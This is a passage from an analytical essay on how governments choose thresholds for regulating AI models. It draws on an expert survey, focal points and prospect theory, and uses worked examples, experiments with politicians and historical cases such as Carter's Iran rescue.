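The Oxford survey by Schuett and colleagues measured specialists' support for each kind of threshold. They invited 268 members of an expert network run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and 111 AI researchers from outside the network. Of the 379 people invited, 44 percent took part. Participants came in roughly equal numbers from academia, government, business and civil society, but nearly half lived in the United States or Britain. Every question was optional, and only about 115 people answered the last ones. The scores below are averages on the survey's scale from −2 to 2.

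| Type of threshold | Should it exist? | A use with more support |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.28 | Extra risk assessment for models above it (0.97) |
| Capability | 1.13 | Showing when a model needs more safeguards (1.21) |
| Red line, meaning a capability no safeguard makes acceptable | 1.01 | Pausing development once a model crosses it (1.27) |
| Risk | 1.07 | Informing decisions about release (1.22) |

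The experts were close to neutral on having compute thresholds, and they agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20). Participants from business averaged −0.17 on using compute to pick out models for closer scrutiny, while everyone else averaged 0.79. Companies would bear the cost of that scrutiny, which may explain some of the gap.

Capability thresholds were more popular, though the experts also agreed that weaknesses in current tests make them hard to set and apply (1.21). The experts were more willing to stop development over a red line than over an ordinary capability threshold (0.93 versus 0.50).

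The surveyed experts were lukewarm about relying on risk calculations. A strict rule against releasing any model over the risk threshold scored 0.00. Cost-benefit analysis got only modest support as a way to set risk thresholds (0.59), about the same as expert opinion (0.63) and limits from other industries (0.61). The survey records what specialists wanted in 2024, so it is not evidence of why governments chose their thresholds. But if specialists do not think risk estimates are good enough to decide whether a model can be released, it would be surprising if legislators had derived exact cutoffs from them.

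### Easy to measure and easy to agree on

A rival explanation is that governments choose for convenience, picking a measure they can take early and a number that everyone can accept. Compute fits the first part well. Schuett and colleagues ran a public consultation alongside the survey, and 19 of the 45 participants said that compute is useful because it gives a rough indication of capability before anyone builds or releases a model. Twelve said in its favour that it is quantifiable. The main complaint, from 25 participants, was that it is a poor guide to risk.

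The economist Thomas Schelling explained why people might settle on a particular number. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. These answers were no better than the alternatives, but they stood out, so each person could expect the other to think of them. Schelling called such solutions focal points and argued that they also influence open bargaining, where people often agree on round numbers.

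This plausibly applies to AI, though that is an inference. All the compute lines in the EU and American rules are powers of ten. A negotiator who proposed 3 × 10^25 would have to explain the 3, and any explanation would invite a counteroffer. With 10^25, the nearest obvious alternatives are ten times higher or lower, so there is less to haggle over.

A round number can still come from a calculation of risk. An analyst who knows a risk only to within a factor of ten ought to round the answer. When American regulators merged three limits on the dangers of rocket launches, each 30 in a million, they rounded the total from 90 to 100 in a million. Copied thresholds are better evidence that governments choose figures for convenience. California adopted the figure of 10^26 operations two years after the federal order introduced it. By then developers had learned to get more capability from the same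 amount of compute, so a fresh calculation of danger would probably have given a different figure.

Convenience does not easily explain why Europe and the United States chose different powers of ten. Both numbers are equally round and easy to check, so a focal point should have led both governments to the same number. Convenience also does not easily explain why the United States switched to testing for hacking ability, which is harder to measure than compute and can only be tested once a model exists. It seems more likely that officials adopted a better measure of danger once they could, although it helped that the NSA already had expertise in hacking.

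Risk calculations therefore explain most convincingly which dangers governments worry about and which kinds of model they treat more strictly, but they explain the exact cutoffs much less well. Neither the AI Act nor the 2023 American order contains an estimate of expected harm, and a careful official could defend very different thresholds using estimates as uncertain as Righetti's. The clearest difference between the European and American compute thresholds was whether they covered the leading models of the day.

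## How can a gain in AI capability register as a loss?

The officials who set the American and European compute thresholds may have started from different ideas of what was normal. On this reading, the Americans accepted existing models as normal and asked for reports on anything larger, while the Europeans thought the leading models had already gone beyond normal. A simpler explanation is that the Europeans wanted a law that would apply to somebody from its first day. The first explanation is still worth considering, because two governments that agree on every consequence and its probability can choose differently if they measure gains and losses from different starting points.

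Seeing a gain as a loss matters more between rival states. When one country builds a better model, officials in other countries may feel that they have lost something, such as a lead or a future they had planned on, even though their own models are no worse.

Prospect theory is an attempt to describe how people make choices of this kind. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979 and revised it in 1992. Their evidence came mostly from individuals choosing between sums of money, so applying it to governments and AI is an inference, and leaders may not decide this way.

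### Prospect theory step by step

In expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, people judge an outcome by the situation it leaves them in. They multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Kahneman and Tversky changed how the theory treats both utilities and probabilities.

In their theory, a decision-maker first picks a reference point and counts each outcome as a gain or a loss from it. The size of the change, x, then goes into a value function:

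v(x) = x^α for a gain

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for a loss

The exponents α and β are below 1, so each further unit of gain or loss counts for less than the one before, which is called diminishing sensitivity. For example, going from no loss to a loss of 10 feels worse than going from a loss of 100 to a loss of 110. The multiplier λ is the strength of loss aversion. If λ is 2, a loss feels twice as bad as a gain of the same size feels good.

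The decision-maker also replaces each probability p with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

This formula is for gains, and for losses δ replaces γ. When γ and δ are both below 1, people give small probabilities too much weight and moderate or large ones too little. The value of a gamble with one possible gain and one possible loss is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its weight. If both outcomes are gains, or both are losses, the larger one gets the weight w(p) and the smaller one gets 1 − w(p).

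To put numbers on these formulas, Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, recruited 25 graduate students for three one-hour sessions. A computer showed each student a gamble and a series of sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount in turn. The point where a student switched showed how much the gamble was worth to them. These are the median answers for gambles over $100:

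| Chance of winning or losing $100 | Average result | Sure gain that was as good as the chance to win | Sure loss that was as bad as the chance of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $5 | $14 | $8 |
| 50 percent | $50 | $36 | $42 |
| 95 percent | $95 | $78 | $84 |

The most relevant figure for rival states is the $84 that the median student would pay, at most, to escape a 95 percent chance of losing $100, although the average loss was $95. People who face a likely loss tend to gamble on avoiding it. When the chance of losing was only 5 percent, the students became cautious and would pay $8 to avoid an average loss of $5. With gains, they were cautious when the gain was likely and gambled when it was unlikely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the whole pattern.

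Another set of questions measured loss aversion more directly. The median student would risk losing $100 on a coin toss only if they could win at least $202.

Fitting the formulas to each student gave median values of 0.88 for both exponents, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ. With these values, a 5 percent chance of a loss gets a weight of 11 percent, and a 95 percent chance gets 85 percent.

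Tversky and Kahneman found that the weighting formula worked reasonably well for probabilities between 5 and 95 percent. Below 5 percent, they wrote, people may greatly exaggerate a small chance or ignore it. Many AI dangers are this unlikely, including the epidemics that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts considered. So the theory can't firmly predict whether a government will be too strict or too lax about very unlikely catastrophes. Its predictions are more reliable for likely losses of moderate size, which is roughly what a state faces when a rival is catching up.

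### A rival's gain, worked through

Suppose a rival trains a new model, and a state will certainly lose 20 units of influence and security if it tolerates the model. The state could instead intervene, perhaps by sabotaging the rival's data centres. This has an even chance of working, in which case the state loses nothing. If it fails, the rival retaliates and the state loses 45 units. The average loss from intervening is 22.5 units, so a state that compared expected values would tolerate the model.

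A state that follows prospect theory, and counts from the position it held before the model appeared, reaches a different answer:

Tolerating: −2.25 × 20^0.88 = −2.25 × 13.96 = −31.4

Intervening: 0.454 × (−2.25 × 45^0.88) = 0.454 × (−64.1) = −29.1

Here 0.454 is the weight people give to a 50% chance of a loss. Intervening is slightly less bad than tolerating, so the state intervenes.

The result needs both diminishing sensitivity and probability weighting. Because of diminishing sensitivity, a loss of 45 feels only about twice as bad as a loss of 20. With that alone, intervening would have a value of −32.1, still slightly worse than tolerating. But the state also gives the 50 percent chance of failure a weight of only 45 percent, which makes it prefer intervening. Loss aversion, the best-known part of the theory, doesn't affect this choice, because both options contain only losses and the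 factor of 2.25 cancels out.

Now suppose that some time passes before the state decides, and that officials come to regard the lower position as normal. Tolerating the model then counts as no change, with a value of 0. A successful intervention would win back 20 units, which is now a gain, and a failed one would cost 25 more:

Intervening: 0.421 × 20^0.88 − 0.454 × 2.25 × 25^0.88 = 5.9 − 17.4 = −11.5

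So the state tolerates the model. The rival's model and the odds of the intervention are exactly what they were before.

| How the state counts | Tolerating | Intervening | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | −20 | −22.5 | Tolerate |
| From its old position | −31.4 | −29.1 | Intervene |
| From its new position | 0 | −11.5 | Tolerate |

The reference point also strongly affects how much danger the state will accept. If the rest of the example stays the same and only the harm from a failed intervention changes, a state that compares expected values will intervene as long as that harm is below 40 units. A state that measures outcomes from its old position will accept up to 49 units of harm, and one that measures from its new position will accept only 27.

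The choice of units does not matter here, because multiplying every loss by ten does not change how the options rank. A real government would still have to measure influence, money and safety on a single scale, and would probably do so badly.

The example should not be applied to disasters. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, point out that a very large loss also reduces people's access to things they need, which makes them more cautious. Levy (1997), in *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations*, notes that the willingness to gamble may disappear when losses are catastrophic. A state competing for influence may behave like the one in the example, but a state that expects a failed intervention to end in nuclear war very likely would not.

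### Four candidates for the reference point

According to Levy, a government's reference point is usually its current position, but it can also come from expectations, aspirations or comparisons with others. The table below uses the same intervention, with its even chance of losing 0 or 45 units, and shows how large a rival's gain must be before the state prefers to intervene, which is in effect the state's threshold.

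| What the state counts from | Rival's gain at which it intervenes |
|---|---|
| No reference point (expected value) | 22.5 |
| Today's position | 18.3 |
| The loss of 10 units it expected | 22.1 |
| The loss of 20 units it expected | 26.4 |
| An aspiration 20 units above today's position | 19.7 |
| Equality with a rival now 50 units behind | 27.4 |

Two governments with identical intelligence about the same rival could set their danger thresholds as far apart as 18 and 27, though these numbers are only illustrative.

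A state that measures gains and losses from the status quo is quick to treat a rival's advance as a loss. At home, the same habit would lead regulators to accept the models already on the market and set the threshold just above them, as the Americans did in 2023. But the status quo changes, so a regulator doing the same three years later would set the threshold much higher without having decided to accept more danger.

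Kőszegi and Rabin argue that people compare outcomes with what they recently expected. An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 feels a loss, even if the money makes them richer than they were. Earlier experiments seemed to show that people compare outcomes with the status quo, but the subjects had good reason to expect the status quo to continue, so the results fit either theory. Where the two theories predict different results, the evidence gives some support to expectations. People in laboratories usually demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it, but this gap is much smaller among experienced traders of sports cards, perhaps because they expect to part with the cards. In *Reference Points and Effort Provision* (2009), Abeler, Falk and colleagues paid people to do a tedious task and found that they worked longer when they had been given reason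 to expect more money.

In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, a person's total utility is the ordinary benefit of an outcome plus a gain or loss from comparing it with what they expected. The expectation can include several possible outcomes. If officials gave a rival an even chance of catching up this year, and it does, they compare the result with both possibilities and feel a loss only against the one in which they stayed ahead. In a simple version of the model, they feel half the loss they would have felt if they had been certain of staying ahead. Good forecasting should therefore make a government calmer about a rival's progress. Forecasting could also have the opposite effect, because a government whose analysts promised a growing lead would count a steady lead as a loss.

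AI matched top virologists at laboratory problems years earlier than most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study expected. If officials had shared those expectations, this theory would predict alarm and stricter rules on biology. The United States published no such rules. But officials may never have heard of the forecast, in which case they had no expectation for AI's progress to contradict.

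A government can feel a loss when nothing has happened if its reference point is an aspiration, such as lasting leadership. The stated aims of the 2026 US order suggest that the White House might have this reference point. Suppose a state aspires to a position 20 units above today's, and its rival has gained nothing. Doing nothing then counts as a certain loss of 20. Officials could instead rush an untested AI system into military use, with an even chance of reaching the aspiration or ending up 25 units below today's position. Measured from the aspiration, that is an even chance of losing 0 or 45. These are the same numbers as in the original example, so the state gambles. A state content with its present position would value the same gamble at −11.5 and refuse it.

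A government that wants its country to lead in AI can set stricter thresholds for a rival, because it sees the rival's catching up as a loss. It also sees a delay to its own country's models as a loss, which is a reason to keep domestic rules light. American policy in 2026 fits this explanation, since it was lighter on domestic developers than on chip sales to China. It also fits a simpler explanation, that officials trust American companies more than they trust the Chinese government.

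The aspiring state's line in the table, 19.7, is a little higher than that of a state that measures gains and losses from today's position. The aspiring state already considers itself 20 units down, so diminishing sensitivity makes a further loss weigh somewhat less. Its ambition therefore makes it slightly less willing to gamble on stopping a rival, though more willing to gamble on getting ahead.

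A government may also judge its position against that of a particular rival. If it is far ahead, the rival's progress only shrinks what it counts as a gain. People are cautious with gains, so it waits longest before intervening. If it is behind, it treats catching up as a goal. Thresholds set this way would move whenever the rival's level did. If the rival was closing the gap and had no comparable safety rule, officials might drop their own even though they still considered it sensible.

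Levy thinks that what researchers often call a bias towards the status quo is a bias towards the reference point, wherever that lies. The bias makes for stability when the two coincide, but it makes a government want to overturn the status quo when its reference point is a position it has lost or never held.

The theory's main weakness is that an analyst with four possible reference points to choose from can explain almost any threshold afterwards by picking the one that fits. Levy described the way people choose reference points as "highly subjective, poorly understood, and basically unexplored". The theory can be tested on a particular government only if the analyst identifies the reference point first, from forecasts, strategy papers or speeches that predate the decision.

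### Adapting quickly to gains and slowly to losses

In the worked example, the state stopped wanting to intervene once it had adapted to its lower position, so the speed of adaptation matters. According to Levy, experiments suggest that people adapt to gains almost at once and to losses much more slowly. He credits the idea partly to *The Political Implications of Loss Aversion*, by fellow political scientist Robert Jervis (1992). People who have had a run of gains treat any setback as a loss and take risks to prevent it, while those who have had a run of losses keep counting from where they began and take risks to get back there.

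In AI, this would make a shift in the balance between two states more dangerous than either intends. Suppose country A overtakes country B by 20 units. Officials in A quickly come to think of the new lead as theirs, while officials in B still think of the old position as theirs, so both governments claim the same 20 units. If B tries to win them back with export controls or a crash programme, A sees an attack on what it already has, while B believes it is only restoring the balance. Both sides then see themselves as avoiding a loss, which is the situation in which the theory predicts the most willingness to gamble.

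Loss aversion also affects domestic thresholds. A hospital that has used a model for six months would experience a recall as a loss, while a hospital still waiting for the model would see a delay as a forgone gain. A government should therefore find it easier to delay a release than to recall a model, even if both would prevent the same amount of harm. This gives some support to thresholds that officials can apply before release. The argument is weaker if people measure losses against what they expected, because customers counting on a launch date would also experience a delay as a loss.

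In Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, by contrast, the reference point follows beliefs after the same short lag for gains and losses. In their example, a woman learns five minutes in advance that she will not receive $100 she had long expected. She believes the news at once, but five minutes later it still feels like a loss. With more time, that feeling should fade. If reference points follow expectations in this way, the danger from a state that has suffered a setback should pass once its officials accept the rival's gain as permanent. If Jervis and Levy are right, officials may accept the gain as permanent and still try to reverse it for years.

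Levy acknowledges that the literature he reviewed contained little on how quickly different people adapt, or under what conditions, and that most of its evidence came from laboratories. A new government might adapt faster than its predecessor because it did not preside over the loss, but it might adapt more slowly if it won office by promising to undo that loss.

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

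Marginal-risk tests are designed to use the status quo as their reference point. If the developer updates that reference point with every release, it adjusts fully and immediately to each new level of danger, faster than any official would.

Take a country where the yearly chance of a serious AI-assisted attack is 1 percent. Its regulator allows any model that adds no more than 0.25 percentage points to the risk from existing models. Five models come out over two years:

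| Release | Added risk (percentage points) | Result of the test | Yearly risk afterwards | Total added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | Pass | 1.20 percent | 0.20 |
| Second | 0.15 | Pass | 1.35 percent | 0.35 |
| Third | 0.24 | Pass | 1.59 percent | 0.59 |
| Fourth | 0.18 | Pass | 1.77 percent | 0.77 |
| Fifth | 0.23 | Pass | 2.00 percent | 1.00 |

All five models pass, even though together they double the risk. A developer that had gone straight from the starting point to the fifth model would have failed, because it would have added a full percentage point of risk, four times the limit. The regulator therefore accepts or rejects the same final danger depending on how many steps led up to it. This can happen without cheating, though a developer that understood the rule could divide a large advance into several releases.

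Still, there is a good argument for judging a model only by the risk it adds, as the test does. If a terrorist could get the same help from a textbook or last year's model, blocking the new one would not prevent the attack. In the example, refusing the fifth model would lower the yearly risk from 2.00 to 1.77 percent. The other 0.77 points of AI risk would remain, and the public would lose whatever benefits the fifth model offered. A calculating government would also look at this 0.23-point difference, because a safeguard's value depends on how much it reduces risk. It would also seem unfair to punish the fifth developer for what the first four did.

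This argument is sound for a single release but weak for a series, because the baseline for the fifth model consists largely of earlier models that passed the same test. If five companies made the five models, each can truthfully say that its model added little and that most of the danger already existed, and no one is responsible for the doubling. Some companies also reserve the right to relax their own safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model without them.

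The argument also depends on the existing models remaining available unchanged. This is true of open models, which people have already downloaded, but developers of closed models can withdraw them or add safeguards. If the first four models in the example are closed, the regulator can do more than allow or refuse the fifth. It could make all five developers improve their safeguards, so it would be wrong to treat the 0.77 points as fixed.

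One remedy is to use two tests. The first would compare each model with those already available. The second would compare the total risk with its level on a fixed date, and might allow a rise of no more than 0.5 points. The third release in the table, which brings the total to 0.59, would fail the second test. That would not have to mean a ban, but somebody would have to decide whether the country should accept the extra risk. The third developer would also be blamed for exceeding the limit, even though the first two had caused most of the rise. Present estimates are not good enough to add up over several years, but even a rough running total would show officials the cumulative increase, which they can miss if they only compare each model with those already available.

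A fixed date would not stop officials from adapting. After two years at 2 percent, the old level of 1 percent may look outdated, and the regulator may face pressure to move the date forward.

### Sudden and gradual gains

The same arithmetic applies to a rival state's progress. Suppose the rival could gain 20 units in a single leap. A state counting from its old position would intervene at once, as in the worked example. Now let the rival advance 5 units at a time, with the same intervention available after each step. What the state does depends on how fast it adapts:

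| Type of state | When it intervenes | Rival's total gain by then |
|---|---|---|
| Never adapts | Fourth step | 20 |
| Compares expected values | Fifth step | 25 |
| Adapts fully after every step | Sixth step | 30 |

The state that adapts would have fought over a sudden gain of 20, but it tolerates a gradual gain of 25 and acts only at 30. This assumes that officials never look ahead to the next step and that intervention stays equally likely to succeed. But a rival with more capable AI would probably be harder to stop, so a state that waited for the sixth step might act too late.

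A state will fail to respond to small steps only if it gets used to them. If states adapt to losses as slowly as Jervis and Levy suggest, officials will add the steps together and the state will act at the fourth. The theory clearly predicts that a sudden gain should provoke a strong reaction and more willingness to take risks than the expected losses justify. Its prediction for gradual gains is uncertain because a government that treats each new level as normal should react late, while one that remembers what it had should react early.

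It also matters whether officials expected the gain. Kőszegi and Rabin extended their model to financial risk in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2007). In the model, people surprised by a risk behave much as they do in the original prospect theory, and dislike paying for insurance against losses. If they expected both the risk and the chance to insure against it, they become cautious and buy the insurance. Similarly, a government that expected a rival's AI hacking model might pay to repair its own networks, while one taken by surprise would be more tempted by sabotage.

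If this is right, secrecy between rivals is dangerous whatever the secret models can do, because a state that hides three years of steady progress and then reveals it turns a gradual gain into a sudden one. Regular exchanges of test results would spread the bad news over many small updates, but they would also give a rival's leaders more chances to get used to a level of danger that they should perhaps have refused to accept.

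The 2007 paper also finds that people who already expect to take a risk become less averse to it and to additional risks. A government that has spent months planning to intervene if a rival reaches some level of capability may therefore find it easier to do so when that happens. That would make its red line more credible to the rival, and more dangerous if officials had drawn it in the wrong place.

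Domestic thresholds mostly face gradual change, since a new model usually improves only moderately on its predecessor. A fixed cutoff such as the European one does not adapt by itself, but the Commission can raise it. It might do so because new evidence showed that models of that size were safe, which would be a decision about risk, or because such models had become ordinary, in which case officials would have grown used to a danger without finding out how large it was.

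## Do leaders and governments decide the way prospect theory says?

Prospect theory describes fairly well how most people choose in experiments, and politicians respond to losses much as everyone else does. The evidence that the theory explains how governments decide is weaker. No published experiment seems to have tested whether officials or the public treat a rival's gain in AI as a loss.

### Repeating the original experiments

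In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky put each of their questions to between 64 and 141 students and university staff. In *Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision under Risk* (2020), Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues repeated 17 of the 20 questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries. The pooled results had the same majority answer for 15 of the 16 questions that had a clear majority in 1979. The case against expected utility theory rested on comparing answers across questions, and 12 of the 13 comparisons replicated. But 77 percent of the effects measured in individual countries were smaller than the originals.

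The reflection effect, the tendency to play safe with likely gains but gamble to avoid likely losses, matters most for rival states but was the least reliable finding. In 1979, 80 percent of participants preferred a certain gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80 percent chance of 4,000. When the same sums were losses, 92 percent preferred the gamble. This reversal appeared again in all 19 countries, but when the choice was between a 25 percent chance of 3,000 and a 20 percent chance of 4,000, it appeared in only three. Oliver (2018) tested the effect with both money and years of life, and found only qualified support for it with money.

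So people seem to gamble mostly when the alternative is a certain or nearly certain loss, and leaders seldom face one. Levy cautioned in 1997 that experiments usually offer a safe option, whereas most foreign policy choices are between one risk and another. This difference can change the theory's prediction. In the last section's example, a state was certain to lose 20 units if it tolerated a rival's model, so it preferred to intervene, which carried an even chance of losing 45. If tolerating the model instead meant an even chance of losing 40, the average loss would still be 20, but tolerating would have a value of −26.2 and intervening −29.1, so the state would leave the model alone. A government whose analysts call the loss of its lead certain may therefore be readier to gamble than one whose analysts call it possible, even if both expect the same average loss.

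Researchers disagree more about loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains, but Booij, van Praag and van de Kuilen (2010) estimated a factor of 1.6 for the Dutch general population. Brown, Imai and colleagues pooled 607 estimates in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (2024) and reached 1.96, while a smaller meta-analysis by Walasek, Mullett and Stewart found 1.31. Gal and Rucker argue in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (2018) that losses outweigh gains only in some settings, and that inertia explains many of the standard examples. On their view, a regulator may leave an old compute threshold in place because of inertia rather than loss aversion.

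This dispute affects some predictions about AI much more than others. In the worked example, a state that had got used to its lower position refused to gamble on winning it back, and it would still refuse if it had no loss aversion. But the prediction that governments will find it much harder to recall a model than to delay one depends heavily on the loss aversion factor. If the factor is 1.3, a recall would feel only slightly worse than a delay.

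Prospect theory also describes the average person better than it describes any particular one. It could account for 91 percent of the choices in the 2020 study, against about 44 percent for expected utility theory, but the comparison favors prospect theory because any choice that fits expected utility theory also fits some version of prospect theory. Ruggeri and colleagues note that an earlier replication tested nine of the theory's patterns and found nobody who showed them all, which makes it harder to predict what one president will do.

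### Experiments with politicians

Politicians might decide differently from ordinary citizens, because voters and parties select them and their job involves making risky decisions. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave the same tasks to members of parliament and ordinary citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel.

One task was the "Asian disease" problem. In its usual form, an outbreak threatens to kill 600 people, and participants choose between two programmes. One saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Other participants see the same choice described in deaths, so the first programme means 400 people die for certain. The outcomes are identical in both versions, but the first wording presents them as gains and the second as losses.

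The study's supporting materials give these results:

| Choice | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Took the gamble when the wording was about lives saved | 41 percent | 36 percent |
| Took the gamble when the wording was about deaths | 80 percent | 71 percent |
| Put more money into a disappointing loan programme | 84 percent | 71 percent |
| Chose whichever economic plan the question called the status quo | 67 percent | 64 percent |

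Changing the wording shifted the politicians' choices by 39 percentage points and the citizens' by 35. Only 154 politicians did this task, and among the 29 in Israel the shift was too small to distinguish from chance. Still, the overall result is hard to reconcile with the idea that experience in office makes people immune to framing. Sheffer and Loewen (2019) found that similar wording also affected choices among 440 local politicians in the United States.

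The loan task is less convincing than it looks as evidence that politicians keep spending on a failing project because of what they have already lost. In the task, a government had invested $500 million in loans to small businesses and recovered all but $50 million or $200 million, depending on the version. Officials wanted another $100 million and projected that they would recover both the new money and the shortfall. A politician who believed them should have said yes, because $100 million would bring in at least $150 million. Support was also slightly lower when the earlier loss was larger, but it should have been higher if past losses were driving the decision. Politicians may simply trust official projections more than citizens do.

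Linde and Vis (2016), in *Do politicians take risks like the rest of us?*, found that members of the Dutch parliament departed from expected utility in the direction prospect theory predicts, but less than other people did. An earlier experiment by Fatas, Neugebauer and Tamborero, *How politicians make decisions under risk*, compared politicians with students and found much the same. According to Vis and Stolwijk, in *In ‘A League of Their Own?’*, the Dutch members showed the reflection effect but distorted probabilities less than students did. In the worked example, a leader who did not distort probabilities would have narrowly tolerated the rival's model.

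Linde and Vis also asked which reference point politicians use when a decision affects both policy and their popularity, and found that votes mattered more than policy. A leader may therefore feel a loss when the polls fall, even if the country's position has improved. A rival's new model might lead an unpopular government to take a risk in response and a popular one to do little, even if both have the same intelligence reports. An analyst who looked only at national power would get both governments' reference points wrong.

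Joshua Kertzer compared elites and the public on a larger scale, in a meta-analysis of 162 experimental effects, and found that only 19 differed significantly between the two groups. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed the result. But after they excluded placebos and other unsuitable cases, only 30 of the remaining 139 effects were significant among elites, and two groups will look alike if an experiment affects neither of them. Elites and the public differed in 63 percent of those 30 cases, though choosing cases because elites reacted strongly also makes a gap more likely. Weak effects are less of a concern for the Asian disease results, since the wording clearly affected both groups.

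### Carter in Iran and Roosevelt before Munich

Outside the laboratory, researchers must work out from documents what a leader regarded as normal. Political scientist Rose McDermott did this for President Jimmy Carter in *Risk-Taking in International Politics* (1998). Militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and the following April Carter sent eight helicopters into the Iranian desert to begin a complicated hostage rescue. Too few arrived in working order, so Carter called off the mission. Eight servicemen died when a helicopter hit a transport plane during the withdrawal.

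McDermott argues that Carter was still comparing his options with the situation before the embassy was seized. By that standard, further talks meant accepting a loss, while the rescue offered a chance to undo it completely. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, who resigned over the mission, was more willing to accept the new situation and wait.

But Carter's decision also makes sense without prospect theory. Negotiations had just broken down, so waiting looked less promising than it had in the winter. Summer would bring shorter nights and hotter air, which would make a helicopter raid harder. Someone who only compared expected outcomes could have chosen to try in April. Carter's disagreement with Vance does not settle whether prospect theory explains the decision, because the two men also had different forecasts. Vance thought Iran would free the hostages once they were no longer politically useful,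 as it did in January 1981, and feared that a raid would lead it to seize other Americans.

A better test would be a case where a leader's choice changed while the forecast stayed the same. Barbara Farnham looked for one in *Roosevelt and the Munich Crisis* (1992). In September 1938, as Hitler threatened Czechoslovakia, President Franklin Roosevelt at first stayed out of the crisis. On 26 September he publicly appealed to Hitler and the other leaders to keep negotiating. Farnham argues that Roosevelt had learned little new about how likely war was or what it would do, but that as war came closer, he began to feel it as a loss he had to prevent.

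However, the situation was also changing. Hitler had increased his demands only days earlier, after Britain and France had agreed to the previous ones, and war was probably more likely on the 26th than it had been a week before. A public appeal also had few drawbacks, so a president who weighed benefits against drawbacks might have sent one as soon as the chance of war passed a certain level, without any change of reference point.

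Case studies like these also tend to start from a dramatic gamble and work backwards to the loss behind it. Testing whether losses cause gambles would require counting the leaders who suffered a loss and didn't gamble. There may be many of them in AI, since most governments have done nothing reckless as foreign models pulled ahead of their countries' own.

### Objections from outside the laboratory

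In *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory* (2001), Barry O'Neill questions whether it makes sense to call most foreign policy decisions risk-seeking. When the stakes are money or lives, a researcher can compare a gamble with its average result. Influence and prestige don't come in units that can be averaged, so a researcher can't tell whether a leader who turns down the safe option loves risk or just wants the prize very badly.

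Suppose a government can settle for equality with its rival in AI or take an even chance of leading or falling behind. If it gambles, it may be judging outcomes against a lead it used to have, so that equality looks like a loss. Or its officials may believe that the winner will take nearly everything, and value leading at 100, equality at 10 and falling behind at 0. The gamble is then worth 50 on average, compared with 10 for equality, which explains the choice without a reference point. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher has to find out how much officials value equality before seeing what they choose.

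A similar problem arises when researchers choose the reference point after the decision. Vieider and Vis (2019), in *Prospect Theory and Political Decision Making*, criticise political scientists for borrowing only parts of the theory and using them to rationalise past decisions. Jonathan Mercer reviewed the same difficulties in *Prospect Theory and Political Science* (2005) and was more forgiving because he thought few of them were unique to prospect theory. This is fair, since the calculated-risk explanation is just as flexible, but that flexibility makes both explanations hard to test.

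A more practical worry is that experiments use small or imaginary stakes, and participants might think harder if a city's safety depended on their answers. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, offered students in Nairobi very large payments for avoiding four common errors of reasoning. The students spent about 40 percent longer on their answers but did little or no better. None of the four errors was a response to losses, so the result only makes it less plausible that high stakes cure biases in general.

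To learn whether stakes matter for prospect theory, researchers would have to test how loss wording changes people's choices, both with real stakes and with imaginary ones. *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects* (Fitzgerald, 2024) explains that the more common comparison, of average behavior under real and imaginary stakes, is not enough, because people might be equally cautious on average in both settings and still react differently to a change of wording.

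### From leaders to governments

Prospect theory describes how individuals choose, but ministries, parliaments and alliances set AI thresholds. Levy warned that a theory of individual choice does not automatically apply to groups. Discussion might correct one member's bias or strengthen a bias that everyone shares.

Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, compared groups with individuals on three biases that can make conflict more likely: the willingness to gamble over losses, the tendency to reject a proposal because a rival made it, and the tendency to assume that harmful acts are deliberate. Groups showed these biases about as strongly as individuals did. Groups in which one member had the final say did not differ significantly from groups that decided together, and more diverse groups were no less biased.

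Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette (*Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call*, 2022) that the work challenges the idea of groups as a "panacea" for bad decisions. Kertzer applied the work to the war in Ukraine. Vladimir Putin seemed willing to take more military risks after the invasion went worse than expected, and Kertzer doubted that discussion with advisers would make him less willing.

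This is good evidence against the claim that prospect theory must fail for states because they are groups. It is weaker evidence that states behave like individuals, because the groups were small and their members were not officials and had no departments to defend. In a real government, people often judge gains and losses from different reference points. A defence ministry may compare the country's AI with a rival's, while a commerce ministry compares this year's AI sales with last year's. If a rival catches up while domestic sales boom, the defence ministry sees a loss and the commerce ministry sees a gain, and the result depends on which of them the leader listens to.

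Leaders also differ in how well they handle advice. Elizabeth Saunders argues in *No Substitute for Experience* (2017) that the balance of experience between leaders and advisers affects decisions on war. George W. Bush had several of his father's advisers but far less foreign policy experience than his father, so he was less able to question their advice. Few leaders have much experience with frontier AI. By Saunders's logic, they may often set AI thresholds using the reference point of whichever adviser seems to understand the technology.

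Prospect theory is even harder to apply to large bodies that bargain in the open. The European compute threshold came out of negotiations between the Parliament and the member states, and the participants may have had dozens of different reference points. The theory is a better guide to a decision a president makes with a few advisers, such as whether to sabotage a rival's data centre, than to the wording of a statute.

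### A fair test on AI thresholds

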